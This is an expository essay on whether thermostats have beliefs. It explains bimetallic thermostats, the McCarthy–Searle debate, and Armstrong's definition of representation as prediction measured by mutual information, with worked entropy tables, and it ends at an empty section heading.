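# Does a thermostat have beliefs? Representation as prediction across a range of environments

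## Thermostats, beliefs and representations

A thermostat keeps a room near a chosen temperature by switching a heater on and off. It is also a standard example in the philosophy of mind. The computer scientist John McCarthy wrote in 1979 that one can ascribe beliefs to machines as simple as thermostats, and the philosopher John Searle replied in 1980 that any theory with this consequence is false. They agreed about how a thermostat works. The mechanism is simple enough to describe in a page, so people who disagree about whether a thermostat has beliefs probably disagree about what a belief is, or about what it takes for one thing to stand for another.

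### How a thermostat works

The simplest mechanical thermostat uses two metals that expand by different amounts when they warm up. For each degree Celsius, brass lengthens by 18 to 19 parts in a million and steel by 10.8 to 12.5, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Bimetallic strip*. In a strip ten centimetres long, one degree of warming therefore lengthens a brass layer by less than a thousandth of a millimetre more than a steel layer. That difference alone would be far too small to work a switch, but the layers are bonded face to face, so the strip bends, with the brass on the outside of the curve. Its free end moves much further than either layer lengthens.

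The strip in a room thermostat is usually a spiral. One end connects to a power source and to the dial that the householder uses to choose a temperature, called the set point. The other end sits close to a contact wired to the furnace. Suppose the dial is set to 20 °C and the room is cooling. The brass shrinks more than the steel, so the strip curls towards its brass side. When the temperature falls somewhat below 20 °C, the free end touches the contact, which closes the circuit and starts the furnace. As the room warms, the brass lengthens again and the strip bends back until it leaves the contact, which opens the circuit and stops the furnace.

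A thermostat's switch closes and opens at slightly different temperatures. If the two temperatures were the same, every small draught would start or stop the furnace. The engineering association IEEE describes the simplest thermostat as a two-position controller that acts only when the temperature has left a "dead band" around the set point. The instrument maker JUMO calls the gap between the two switching temperatures the switching hysteresis. In the thermostats of kettles and coffee makers, for example, a small bimetal disc flips inside out at an upper temperature and flips back at a lower one.

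Suppose a thermostat's contact closes when the temperature falls to 19.5 °C and opens when it rises to 20.5 °C. Between those temperatures, the switch's position depends on which threshold the temperature reached last. At 20 °C, for example, the switch is closed if the room was recently cold and is warming up, and open if it was recently warm and is cooling down.

The strip bends according to its own temperature, which can differ from the room's. Designers of spiral room thermostats create such a difference on purpose. They include a short wire that gently heats the strip while the furnace runs, so that the furnace stops a little early and the room does not overshoot the set temperature. Careless placement can also create a difference. *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (McCarthy, 1983) quotes the instructions for an electric blanket, which warn the owner not to put the control on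 a radiator, because there it will "think" the whole room is hot and the bed will be too cold.

### Covarying, representing and believing

X is the position of the switch, open or closed, and x is the temperature of the room. The weakest claim about the two is that X varies with x. Over a winter's day, the switch is mostly closed when the room is cold and mostly open when it is warm. Anyone with a thermometer and a current meter can check this. Many other things vary together, such as the number of rings in a tree stump and the age of the tree. The relation holds in both directions, so the switch's position and the room's temperature are each a guide to the other.

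The claim that X represents x is stronger. It means that the closed switch stands for the coldness of the room, roughly as a map stands for a town. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, lists among the constraints on any theory of representation that A representing B does not imply that B represents A. The town, for example, does not represent the map.

Philosophers call the property of being about something *intentionality*, a technical term that has little to do with intending to act. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* gives the example of someone thinking about a piano, where something in the thought picks out a piano. Beliefs, hopes and memories have intentionality, and so do the names, sentences and pictures that people use to convey them. Intentionality is peculiar because a thought can be about something that doesn't exist. In the example from the Stanford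 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, a person can admire Sherlock Holmes although he never existed. That admiration cannot vary together with Holmes, because two things can vary together only if both exist.

The *content* of a representation is what it presents as being so. A fridge note that reads "no milk left" has the content that there is no milk left, and a note in German could have the same content. Even if a thermostat's closed switch represents something, its content is less clear. It might be that the room is below 19.5 °C, that the room is too cold, or only that the strip is cold. It might also be closer to an order, "heat the room". Martínez distinguishes indicative content, which informs, from imperative content, which directs someone or something to act, and notes that some representations have both. He also separates the question of whether a state is a representation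 from the question of what its content is.

*Misrepresentation* occurs when the content is false on a given occasion. If a walker at dusk takes a fox for a dog, the walker's mental state has the false content that a dog is there. The possibility of error distinguishes representation from some relations that resemble it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* uses the case of Colleen, who may or may not have measles. In the sense in which spots mean measles, they cannot mean it falsely, because if Colleen does not have the disease, her spots did not mean measles. The sentence "Colleen has measles" can be false, because it keeps its meaning whether she is ill or well. The blanket control on the radiator could be either kind of case. It may misrepresent the temperature of the room, or it may only respond correctly to the heat of the radiator, in which case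 the error is the owner's.

The strongest claim is that the thermostat *believes* something about x, for instance that the room is too cold. To believe something is to take it to be the case. People can do this without thinking about it at the time, as most people do with the belief that they have heads. Philosophers usually class belief as a propositional attitude, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) explains. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, so "snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same one. An attitude is a stance that someone takes towards a proposition. If Ana believes that the living room is cold, Ben doubts it and Carla hopes for it, they have different attitudes to the same proposition. Ana's belief is true if that proposition is true, and false if it is false.

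Many philosophers and cognitive scientists distinguish Ana's belief from Carla's hope by what each state does. This approach, functionalism, characterizes a belief by what typically produces it, what actions it typically leads to, and how it interacts with other mental states (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, *Belief*, 2025). A belief that it is raining normally comes from evidence, such as the sight of rain. Together with a wish to stay dry, it leads to picking up an umbrella. Someone who holds it can also conclude that the washing on the line is getting wet. A belief is supposed to fit the world, while a desire, if satisfied, brings the world to fit it, a contrast that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* calls "direction of fit". The thermostat has rough counterparts to both belief and desire, since the switch follows the temperature of the room while the furnace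 brings the room towards the setting on the dial.

Stephen Stich, in *A Content Theory of Belief*, analyses the sentence "S believes that p" along similar lines. The speaker attributes to S a state with the causal role characteristic of beliefs, and uses the words after "that" to specify which belief it is. A state could therefore have content without being a belief, because it lacked that role. Fred Dretske thought that this happens in nature. Certain marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets guide them downwards, away from oxygen-rich surface water, which is toxic to them. Dretske was willing to say that the magnetic system represents the direction of safer water, but he denied that the bacteria have full beliefs, since they have no integrated set of such systems and do not learn by association. He thought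 that exactly how much structure a believer needs depends on where we draw the boundary of the word "belief".

Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act, speak and react in certain ways, whatever the internal mechanism. On their view, a creature might have beliefs without having inner representations of the right sort, or any at all. Mandelbaum and Ballarini report that much of the classic literature counted thermostats and chess computers as believers only on a sufficiently dispositionalist theory, or only in a borrowed sense. Still, most philosophers of mind accept that ordinary cases of belief involve a representation with the same content as the belief.

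### Entropy and mutual information

Covariation comes in degrees, which can be measured with information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948. This measure is relevant to the thermostat because *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically* (Stuart Armstrong, 2018) defines representation by how well one variable predicts another. The simplest example of the measure is a coin.

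Someone tosses a fair coin and covers it. Let x now be the face that landed upwards. *Entropy*, written H(x), measures how uncertain an observer is about x before receiving any news. To calculate it, take each possible outcome, multiply its probability p by the base-2 logarithm of 1/p, and add up the results:

H(x) = Σ p log₂(1/p)

For the fair coin this gives ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1. The unit is the *bit*, the amount of information an observer gains by ruling out half of the probability. A coin with two heads has an entropy of zero because it is certain to land heads. A bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.469 bits.

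Now a reporter looks under the cover and announces "heads" or "tails". Let X be the announcement. The reporter has poor eyesight and gets it wrong one time in ten, whichever face is up. After hearing "heads", a listener who knows this should give heads a probability of 0.9 and tails 0.1. The remaining uncertainty is 0.469 bits, the same as for the bent coin, and it is the same after "tails". The *conditional entropy* H(x|X) is the average of these two uncertainties, weighted by how often each announcement occurs, so here it is also 0.469 bits.

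*Mutual information* is the uncertainty at the start less the uncertainty that remains:

I(X;x) = H(x) − H(x|X)

For this reporter it is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits, so an error rate of ten per cent removes nearly half of the information. Shannon explained why in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, using a channel that garbles one symbol in a hundred. Such a channel delivers 0.919 bits per symbol rather than 0.99, because the recipient does not know which symbols are wrong. Shannon then supposed that the noise is so bad that half the symbols arrive wrong. The other half arrive right by luck, but the recipient learns nothing and could do equally well by tossing a coin.

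The same calculation gives the following values for a fair coin and reporters of varying reliability.

| How often the reporter is wrong | H(x\|X), in bits | I(X;x), in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 1 |
| 1 time in 100 | 0.081 | 0.919 |
| 1 time in 10 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| 1 time in 4 | 0.811 | 0.189 |
| 1 time in 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Always | 0 | 1 |

The last row is correct because a reporter who is always wrong about the coin is as informative as one who is always right. A listener who knows this can reverse each false report and predict the coin perfectly. Mutual information measures how much one variable helps to predict another, and its formula does not depend on whether the reports are true.

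A signal can be right most of the time and still carry no information. Suppose a reporter always announces "heads" without looking at the bent coin, which lands heads nine times in ten. Nine announcements in ten are true, but the listener's uncertainty is 0.469 bits both before and after the announcement, so the mutual information is zero. Similarly, a thermostat whose switch has jammed shut in a house that is nearly always cold is usually right, but the switch carries no information about the temperature.

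*A Visual Introduction to Information Theory* lists several properties of mutual information. It is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. It detects any statistical dependence between them, while ordinary correlation detects only straight-line relationships. It is symmetric, so I(X;x) = I(x;X), which makes it like covariation and unlike representation. It can never exceed the smaller of the two variables' entropies. A switch with two positions has an entropy of at most one bit, so its position at a given moment can provide at most one bit of information about the temperature, however finely the temperature varies.

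All of these numbers depend on the probabilities used to calculate them. Bending the coin or changing the reporter's habits changes the mutual information, even though the reporter may be standing in the same place and saying the same words.

Measuring how closely the thermostat's switch follows the room's temperature leaves two questions open. When does an inner state represent something outside it? And when does a system that represents something also believe something?

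## McCarthy's case for thermostat beliefs and Searle's objection

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), McCarthy gave two standards for when to describe a machine as believing, knowing or wanting something. Such an ascription is *legitimate* when it expresses the same information about the machine as it does about a person. It is *useful* when it helps someone understand the machine's structure, predict what it will do, or repair or improve it.

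Ascribing beliefs to a machine may be legitimate but of little use. McCarthy thought that ascribing beliefs is most straightforward for machines whose structure we know, such as thermostats, but most useful for things whose structure we know very incompletely. He added that it is perhaps never logically necessary, even for humans.

McCarthy also wanted to ascribe mental qualities to machines one at a time. He wrote that they have "rather varied little minds", and he declined in advance to answer critics who think a machine cannot have one mental quality without having another. On this approach, a thermostat can have beliefs without having feelings, a language or beliefs about its own beliefs.

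McCarthy saw reasons to ascribe beliefs to a computer program even when we have its complete listing and could in principle work out everything it will do by simulating it. We usually cannot observe the program's state at a given moment, and the simulation might run a billion times too slowly. A repairer can also diagnose a fault as a false belief, and then examine only enough of the program to find how that belief arose. McCarthy's example was a time-sharing system, a program that divides one computer among many users. If it will not run a user's job, it may believe that the user does not want to run, has just run, or has used up his quota. A technician can often test these hypotheses while knowing very little about the program's inner workings.

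### Judging a whole scheme of beliefs

McCarthy wrote a scheme for ascribing beliefs as a predicate, B(s,p), which means that the machine believes the sentence p when it is in state s. For a simple machine, B amounts to a table with states in one column and sentences in the other. We choose the language of the sentences for our convenience, and the machine need not contain the sentences in any form. McCarthy could therefore discuss the beliefs of dogs, corporations and thermostats without supposing that any of them use English.

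Nothing so far rules out a silly table, such as one that pairs a closed switch with the sentence "Wellington won the battle of Waterloo". A general definition, B(W,M,s,p), could rule it out by settling whether any machine M in any world W believes sentence p in state s, but McCarthy thought such a definition was impossible. He instead proposed a *second-order* definition, β(W,M,B), which applies to a whole scheme B rather than to single beliefs. It is true when B is a good notion of belief for M in W, meaning that B agrees with our ideas of what M would believe. The beliefs themselves may be false, and sometimes must be if the scheme is to help us find faults.

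McCarthy compared ascribing beliefs to a machine to breaking a cipher. A codebreaker guesses the cipher system and accepts the guess if it turns the coded text into a plausible message. The codebreaker never proves that the solution is the only one, but a second solution almost never turns up unless the text is very short. McCarthy likewise expected that two very different ways of ascribing beliefs to a system of practical interest would rarely both work well. When several are reasonably good, he counted the machine as believing only what they all ascribe to it.

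The exception for short texts is a problem for the thermostat example, because a thermostat has very few states and does very little. McCarthy offered two schemes for ascribing beliefs to it and wrote that it was not clear which was better.

### The thermostat's three beliefs

McCarthy's thermostat turns the heat on when the temperature is a degree below the setting, turns it off when the temperature is a degree above, and otherwise leaves the heat as it is. His simplest scheme ascribes one of three beliefs to it, together with the goal "The room should be OK". With the dial at 20 °C, the scheme looks like this.

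| Temperature | Belief | What the thermostat does |
|---|---|---|
| 19 °C or below | "The room is too cold" | Turns the heat on |
| Between 19 and 21 °C | "The room is OK" | Leaves the heat as it is |
| 21 °C or above | "The room is too hot" | Turns the heat off |

Under this scheme, the thermostat has no other beliefs, not even about whether the heat is on. McCarthy gave the same answer in conversation. Searle recalls asking him what beliefs his thermostat had and being told it had three: too hot, too cold and just right (reproduced in Futility Closet's *Hot Air*, 2024).

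McCarthy assigned the beliefs to the thermostat's states "in the obvious way". In a mechanical thermostat, those states would have to be something like how far the metal strip has bent, rather than the positions of the switch. The switch has only two positions, and at 20 °C, when the thermostat believes "The room is OK" under McCarthy's scheme, the switch may be in either.

McCarthy's other scheme gives the thermostat one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be. He preferred this scheme for considering errors in the thermometer, since the thermostat can then be wrong about the temperature itself.

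β judges such schemes by several criteria, and McCarthy compared the three-belief scheme with them. One criterion is that beliefs should change in a reasonable way. New beliefs should follow from old ones, or arrive as messages or observations, and they should not change too rapidly. The thermostat does well here. Its beliefs come from observation, and one replaces another only when the temperature crosses a threshold.

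The beliefs should also be as consistent as possible. McCarthy judged that they are, "because all the beliefs are independent of one another". That reason seems wrong, since a room cannot be both too hot and too cold. The scheme is consistent because it never ascribes more than one of the three beliefs at a time.

If a scheme for ascribing beliefs to a machine also includes goals, the machine should do what it believes will achieve them. The scheme is better the more of the machine's behaviour it explains in this way. The thermostat meets this criterion best, because its beliefs and goal together explain everything it does. It calls for heat when it believes the room is too cold and stops the heat when it believes the room is too hot.

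The scheme does worse on the requirement that a set of beliefs should contain the more obvious consequences of its members. If the room is too cold, it follows that the room is not too hot, but the scheme does not include that belief. McCarthy acknowledged that the thermostat does no reasoning. Someone could add the missing sentences to the table, but they would explain nothing more about what the thermostat does, and another of McCarthy's criteria favours the scheme with fewer beliefs when two schemes explain the same behaviour. By that rule even "The room is OK" looks dispensable, because the thermostat does nothing when it has that belief.

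McCarthy's remaining criteria hardly apply to a thermostat. A machine that makes assertions should believe them, unless it has the goal of lying, but a thermostat sends only commands. We may also sometimes want to ascribe to a machine beliefs about its own mind, but McCarthy ascribed no such beliefs to the thermostat.

Economy also rules out ascribing beliefs to a stone that neither changes nor behaves, because there is nothing for them to explain. However, the criterion compares belief schemes only with each other, not with a description of the metal strip, the contact and the furnace, which explains the same behaviour without beliefs. The criteria can therefore pick out the best beliefs to ascribe to a thermostat, but they do not settle whether to ascribe any. McCarthy's answer to that question depends on how useful the ascription is to us.

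### What the ascription is good for

McCarthy wrote that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a simple thermostat to understand it, and that doing so is "of modest intellectual benefit". He used the example because its simplicity makes clear what ascribing beliefs involves, and partly to provoke people who regarded all talk of machine beliefs as sloppy. He also did not think that a machine's complexity determines whether beliefs can be ascribed to it. He found it hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to a car, which is more complex than a thermostat.

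McCarthy also denied that the thermostat needs the concept "too cold". Our sentence "The room is too cold" has separate words for the room and for coldness, but the thermostat has a single state that we label with the whole sentence.

The best argument for ascribing beliefs to thermostats is that the same three beliefs and goal fit thermostats with different mechanisms, such as one that measures temperature with a metal strip and one that uses an electronic sensor. McCarthy observed that the belief structure is more constant across all possible thermostats than the mechanisms are, and he preferred schemes that cover a family of machines to schemes that cover only one. Someone who doesn't know how a particular thermostat works inside can still use the scheme to predict what it will do. This is an advantage over a description of the mechanism, although a description in terms of control, such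 as "it turns on the heat below 19 °C", would fit every such thermostat equally well.

McCarthy gave an example of fault-finding from his own house, where separate thermostats controlled the flow of hot water to the upstairs and downstairs, and a third controlled when the furnace heated the water. When the upstairs became too hot, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was too cold there or the furnace's thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. Neither was mistaken; a controller had "tried" to shut off the water but could not because a valve had stuck.

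The words "believed", "tried" and "couldn't" separate three faults that need different repairs. A plumber could make the same distinctions by talking about a bad sensor upstairs, a bad sensor in the tank and a bad valve, so the mental words are convenient but not necessary. McCarthy also used mental words to describe what the system lacked. He saw no reason to say that it knew it had failed to stop the water, and he wrote that a better system would know whether its actions had succeeded, report its failures and adapt to them.

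A thermostat whose wires to the furnace have been cut is a harder case for McCarthy. The strip still bends as the room cools, but the furnace no longer responds. McCarthy wanted to say that the thermostat still knows whether the room is too cold, because saying so would help someone repair it. His "excuse", as he called it, was that we are entitled to think of the device as a broken temperature control system and not only as a collection of parts.

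This fits McCarthy's general preference for defining mental qualities by a system's internal state rather than by its behaviour. He argued that a belief need not show in behaviour, since one person may think another thick-headed and be too polite to say so. The comparison is imperfect because the polite person stays silent to avoid giving offence, whereas the thermostat's inaction has no mental explanation. Its behaviour no longer serves its supposed goal, so the case for ascribing beliefs to it now relies on what it would do if repaired.

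### Searle's objection

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) quoted McCarthy's remark about thermostats while attacking the view he called strong AI, that a computer with the right program literally understands things and has other mental states. The paper's main argument is the Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a person who understands no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules for handling symbols. The remark appears where Searle rejects the reply that the whole system of person, rules and paper understands Chinese. He argued that if input, output and a program between them are enough for understanding, then his stomach understands too, since at some level of description it processes information.

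Searle then argued that a science of the mind must be able to distinguish systems that have minds from systems that do not, because otherwise it cannot explain what is special about minds. The distinction must also be *intrinsic* to the systems, meaning it cannot depend on who is looking at them. If it did, he wrote, anyone could treat people as having no minds and hurricanes as having them.

Searle's central premise is that the study of the mind starts from certain facts, including that humans have beliefs and that thermostats, telephones and adding machines do not. In his view, any theory that contradicts these facts is false, so McCarthy's theory is false because it implies that thermostats have beliefs. Searle acknowledged that he was asserting this "without argument", since refuting McCarthy was not the aim of his paper.

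The reasoning is valid, but it depends on the premise that thermostats do not have beliefs, which McCarthy denied. A theory of belief does have to take some facts of this kind as given. If it implied that people had no beliefs, it would no longer be about belief. The claim about thermostats is a less secure starting point, because people do talk as if devices knew and thought things. Searle argued that we find it natural to speak of our tools metaphorically because they are extensions of our purposes. In his view, our saying that an automatic door "knows" when to open does not show that the door knows anything.

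In a commentary published alongside Searle's paper, John Marshall suggested that science might overturn the claim that thermostats lack beliefs, as it had overturned the belief that tables are solid. Searle replied that physicists had discovered something new about tables, whereas we already know all the relevant facts about thermostats. To show that thermostats have beliefs in the sense that he does, someone would have to discover, for example, that by some miracle they have nervous systems. This is a good answer to anyone who expects a discovery, but McCarthy did not expect one. He and Searle agreed on the facts about thermostats and disagreed about whether "believes" is a proper way to describe them.

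Searle then asked readers to think for a minute about what it would take for "that hunk of metal on the wall" to have real beliefs. Such beliefs would need propositional content, direction of fit and *conditions of satisfaction*, the circumstances in which the belief is true. They would also have to be capable of being strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic, rational or superstitious. Searle concluded that the thermostat is not even a candidate for having such beliefs.

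Some items on Searle's list count more against McCarthy than others. McCarthy's scheme already pairs a state of the thermostat with a sentence that is true when the room is too cold, and that state is supposed to follow the room's temperature. The scheme thus provides something like content, direction of fit and conditions of satisfaction, although Searle would object that the observer has supplied all of them. The thermostat clearly lacks the other items. It cannot hold "The room is too cold" hesitantly, or cling to it against the evidence. McCarthy could answer that a believer need not have these further mental qualities, and that he had already declined to argue with people who require all of them. Searle did not explain why a belief must be capable of being nervous or superstitious, so this part of the list shows how different thermostats are from people without showing that the difference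 rules out belief.

Finally, Searle argued that McCarthy's claim would ruin strong AI even if it were true. If thermostats have beliefs, then "the mind is everywhere". Searle wanted a theory to explain what distinguishes minds from thermostats and livers, and a theory that attributes beliefs to thermostats cannot do that.

### McCarthy's reply

McCarthy (1980) replied the same year, in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, that Searle had misunderstood him. He denied holding that all machines have beliefs, and said he had not meant to include telephones, light switches and calculators. He wrote that we can usefully ascribe beliefs only to systems "about which someone's knowledge can best be expressed" in that way, and only if the beliefs satisfy axioms like those in his 1979 paper. He thought thermostats were sometimes such systems.

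This reply answers the charge that the mind would be everywhere. McCarthy's original claim was about most machines capable of solving problems, and Searle had stretched it to most of the machines in the room. But the reply does not draw a sharp boundary. A calculator solves arithmetic problems, so it is unclear why McCarthy left it out. The reply also only partly answers Searle's question about what distinguishes minds from thermostats. McCarthy could point out that people reason, have far more beliefs, and have beliefs about their beliefs. But for him these are differences among believers, and Searle wanted a line between believers and everything else.

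McCarthy also gave the example of telling a child that a candle held under the thermostat will "fool it into thinking the room is too hot", so that the furnace shuts off. He considered this a proper use of concepts the child already has. The child knows nothing about metal strips, but knows how people behave when they are fooled, and can work out from that what the thermostat will do.

The candle example is the closest McCarthy came to showing that ascribing a belief can give the same information about a thermostat as about a person. The child reasons from a false belief and a goal to an action, as she would with her brother. But she would also expect her brother to notice the candle, complain, and be harder to fool next time. The thermostat does none of these things, so she has to learn which of her usual conclusions don't apply to it. "It thinks the room is too hot" therefore gives her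 some of the information it would give about a person, and McCarthy did not specify how much of that information the ascription has to give.

McCarthy also compared thermostats to the numbers 0 and 1. If we only dealt with empty collections and single objects, we would not need a number system. Once we have a number system for larger collections, we include 0 and 1 in it. Similarly, he argued, a theory of belief designed for complicated systems should cover simple ones, even though we could understand those without it.

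The comparison explains why a theorist would want to include thermostats. Arithmetic without 0 would be full of exceptions, and a theory of belief that excluded very simple systems would need a reason for where it drew the line. Mathematicians are free to extend the word "number" when it suits them, but Searle did not think "belief" works like this. In his response to the commentaries, he allowed that a future science might replace belief with a broader category that put people and thermostats on one scale. Even then, he wrote, it would still be true that under our present concept people literally have beliefs and thermostats do not. McCarthy's reply therefore does not refute Searle's starting premise, although Searle still had not argued for it.

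### Parts, wholes and explanations

The brain researcher Donald Walter used the thermostat to argue against Searle in a commentary called "The thermostat and the philosophy professor". Searle had found it absurd that a man and a set of water pipes might together understand Chinese when neither does alone. Walter replied that neither a bimetallic strip nor a furnace can keep a room's temperature within limits by itself, but the two together can. Similarly, Searle's retinas and optic nerves do not see, but it does not follow that Searle cannot see.

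Walter was right that a whole can do what none of its parts can. This weakens Searle's appeal to absurdity, but not his main answer to the systems reply. In that answer, the person memorizes the rules and does all the work in his head, so the whole system is inside him, and he still understands no Chinese. Walter's example concerns something that anyone can check with a thermometer. It doesn't settle whether a strip and a furnace together *believe* anything, which is what McCarthy and Searle disagreed about. Searle dismissed the commentary as "a few weak analogies".

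Walter also responded to Searle's claim that we would not attribute intentionality to a robot if we could explain its behaviour without doing so. He cited the writer Douglas Hofstadter's remark that once somebody has programmed a mental function, people soon stop regarding it as essential to real thinking. If explaining how a system works always rules out its having a mind, no machine that we understand could have one.

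McCarthy thought it could be right to ascribe beliefs to a program even when we have its complete listing. Searle disagreed. He thought a robot's behaviour is only evidence of a mind, and that it stops being good evidence once we find another explanation for it. He did not apply the same test to people. He thought that brain processes cause human beliefs, so explaining those processes would not be a reason to deny the beliefs, and he wrote that he knows what mental states are partly by having them. By contrast, we can explain a thermostat's behaviour completely, and nobody claims to know from the inside what it is like to be one.

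### The eye of the beholder

The requirement that beliefs be intrinsic is the hardest part of Searle's objection for McCarthy to answer. In his response to the commentaries, Searle distinguished intrinsic intentionality, which belongs to actual mental states, from ascriptions that depend on an observer, and he said McCarthy had confused the two. For example, the German sentence "Es regnet" means that it is raining only because German speakers use it that way. According to Searle, we speak of a thermostat's beliefs because we built it to serve our purposes and to do a job we would otherwise do using our own beliefs.

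The candle example supports Searle to some extent. Saying that the candle "fools" the thermostat assumes that the thermostat is supposed to respond to the temperature of the room. Like the blanket control on the radiator, the thermostat responds correctly to its own temperature, and it makes a mistake only by a standard set by the people who made and installed it.

McCarthy's criteria limit which beliefs an observer can justifiably ascribe. Someone who ascribed beliefs and goals to a hurricane would have trouble finding a scheme in which it reliably does what it believes will achieve its goals. Someone who claimed that a thermostat believes the room is too cold could be wrong about what it does next. But Searle also worried that an observer might treat people as having no minds, and the criteria do not prevent this. McCarthy had granted that logic perhaps never requires us to ascribe beliefs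 even to humans.

McCarthy's reply to Searle makes the dependence on an observer more explicit, because it ties useful ascription to what "someone" knows and the best way of expressing it. The child with the candle can best express what she knows about the thermostat in terms of belief, while a heating engineer may have no use for the word. If belief were only a matter of usefulness, the same thermostat would have beliefs for the child and none for the engineer. McCarthy could have avoided this problem with his 1979 distinction between legitimate and useful ascriptions, but his reply defends only the useful kind. To meet Searle's requirement, he would need a relation between the thermostat and the room that doesn't depend on the observer, and a reason to think that this relation amounts to belief.

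## Representation defined as prediction

The position of a thermostat's switch helps predict the room's temperature, whether or not anyone finds it useful to say that the thermostat has beliefs. In September 2018, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong defined representation in terms of such predictive relations. In *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically*, he called this a "derisively simple" solution to the symbol grounding problem of how symbols inside a system come to be about things outside it. He thought that people working on the problem had focused too much on how symbols could, in theory, be grounded, and too little on whether a particular symbol is well grounded for a particular concept.

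Armstrong also used the definition to explain Searle's dispute with McCarthy. Armstrong wrote that Searle's denial that a thermostat has beliefs about temperature really reflects how poorly its internal variables correlate with temperature across environments in general. Searle's own argument was that a thermostat was not even a candidate for having beliefs, so one that was never wrong would presumably not have changed his mind. The definition is therefore more promising as an account of representation than of belief.

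### The parts of the definition

According to Armstrong, a variable X inside an agent A is a symbol for a variable x, in a set of environments E, if and only if "knowing X allows one to predict x well within E".

The agent is whatever contains X. Armstrong applied the word equally to a thermostat, a person and an imaginary superintelligent robot, although it suggests something that acts for reasons.

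X has to be able to take different values, so a switch welded shut does not qualify. A thermostat contains several variables that do, such as the position of the switch, the bend of the metal strip, and Armstrong's example, a temperature reading that arrives as a current along a wire from a thermometer. Some may predict the temperature better than others, so "the thermostat represents the temperature" is too vague to test until someone says which variable is supposed to represent it.

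The external variable x must be chosen just as carefully. Armstrong chose the average temperature around the agent. A simpler choice is whether the room is too cold, which suits a switch with two positions.

E is the set of situations across which X has to predict x. Armstrong included it because people who say a device represents something usually have in mind situations where it works, while people who deny this point to situations where it fails. Calculating how well X predicts x also requires the probability of each situation, which E does not include, because common situations should count for more than rare ones.

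The person who knows X and predicts x is an outside observer, so the thermostat itself does not have to know or predict anything. For example, an engineer who can see the switch but not the thermometer can estimate the temperature if she has learned how the switch and the temperature usually go together. "Predict" here includes estimating present conditions as well as future ones.

Armstrong set no threshold for "well", but he suggested two measures: high mutual information between X and x, or low conditional entropy of x given X.

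### A switch that is wrong 2% of the time

Suppose a technician tests a thermostat by making a room clearly too cold in half of the trials and clearly warm enough in the other half. The switch ends up in the wrong position in 2% of the trials, equally often in the cold room and the warm one. On average, 100 trials come out as follows.

| | Switch closed | Switch open | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room too cold | 49 | 1 | 50 |
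| Room warm enough | 1 | 49 | 50 |

Before looking at the switch, an observer gives each state of the room a probability of ½, so H(x) is 1 bit, as for a fair coin. Now the observer sees that the switch is closed. Of the 50 trials with a closed switch, the room was too cold in 49, so the probability of "too cold" rises to 0.98. The uncertainty that remains is

0.98 log₂(1/0.98) + 0.02 log₂(1/0.02) = 0.0286 + 0.1129 ≈ 0.141 bits

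An open switch leaves the same uncertainty, with "warm enough" now the likely answer. The average over both positions is therefore also 0.141 bits, and

I(X;x) = H(x) − H(x|X) = 1 − 0.141 ≈ 0.86 bits

The switch thus provides about 0.86 of a possible 1 bit about whether the room is too cold. Errors have a probability of only 0.02 but account for 0.113 of the 0.141 missing bits.

Mutual information depends on the pattern of the errors as well as their number. If the same thermostat never closed its switch in a warm room, but failed to close it in 2 of every 50 cold trials, it would still be wrong 2% of the time. A closed switch would then always mean the room was cold, leaving doubt only when the switch was open, and the mutual information would rise to about 0.88 bits.

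These figures also measure savings in the length of a message. To report whether the room was too cold in each of 1,000 trials, the technician would need about 1,000 bits. She could send only a list of the trials in which the switch was wrong if the recipient already had a record of the switch's positions. With an efficient code, that list takes about 141 bits.

A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, proposed a similar test in 2009, during an argument about whether control systems contain models of what they control. Under this test, a controller has a model of its environment if and only if there is mutual information between the two, or equivalently, if someone who has the controller can describe the environment in a shorter message. The commenter concluded that a thermostat has a model if its sensor counts as part of the thermostat. The person who had started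 the argument replied that a model is something much narrower. Armstrong's definition is stricter than the 2009 test in that it requires X to predict x *well*, whereas any mutual information above zero passes the earlier test. It also specifies the two variables and the environments, so a device can represent one feature of its surroundings and not another.

### Choosing between the two measures

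For a given x and a given set of environments, the same internal variable is always best on both of Armstrong's measures, because H(x) is fixed and anything that lowers the conditional entropy raises the mutual information by the same amount. Across different situations, the two measures can give different rankings. Here is the technician's thermostat beside two whose switches have jammed shut.

| Switch | How often the room is too cold | H(x\|X), in bits | I(X;x), in bits |
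|---|---|---|---|
| Working, wrong 2% of the time | 50% | 0.141 | 0.859 |
| Jammed shut | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| Jammed shut | 99% | 0.081 | 0 |

By conditional entropy, the jammed switch in the very cold house does better than the working switch in the test room, even though looking at the jammed switch does not help with the prediction. Armstrong says that knowing X "allows" the prediction, which suggests that the knowledge should make a difference, so mutual information fits that wording better.

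Neither measure gives a natural point at which X becomes a symbol, although the "if and only if" in the definition suggests a pass-or-fail test. Someone could stipulate that 0.8 bits is enough, so that 0.86 passes, but it's hard to see what would make 0.8 right and 0.79 wrong. Armstrong accepted this in *Syntax vs semantics: alarm better example than thermostat* (2019), where he argued that no computable agent can track a variable perfectly in every possible environment, so in a sense no symbol is ever perfectly grounded, though some are better grounded than others.

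Treating representation as a matter of degree removes one difficulty in McCarthy's position, because he no longer has to say where in a series of ever simpler machines beliefs stop. But it also changes the question, since Searle had asked which systems have minds and which do not.

Mutual information also does not take into account how complicated the relation between X and x is. It measures how much an observer with unlimited time and computing power could learn about x from X. Suppose an electronic thermostat stores its temperature reading in a cipher that nobody can break. The stored number has just as much mutual information with the temperature as the plain reading had, although nobody could use it to predict anything.

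### An x for every X

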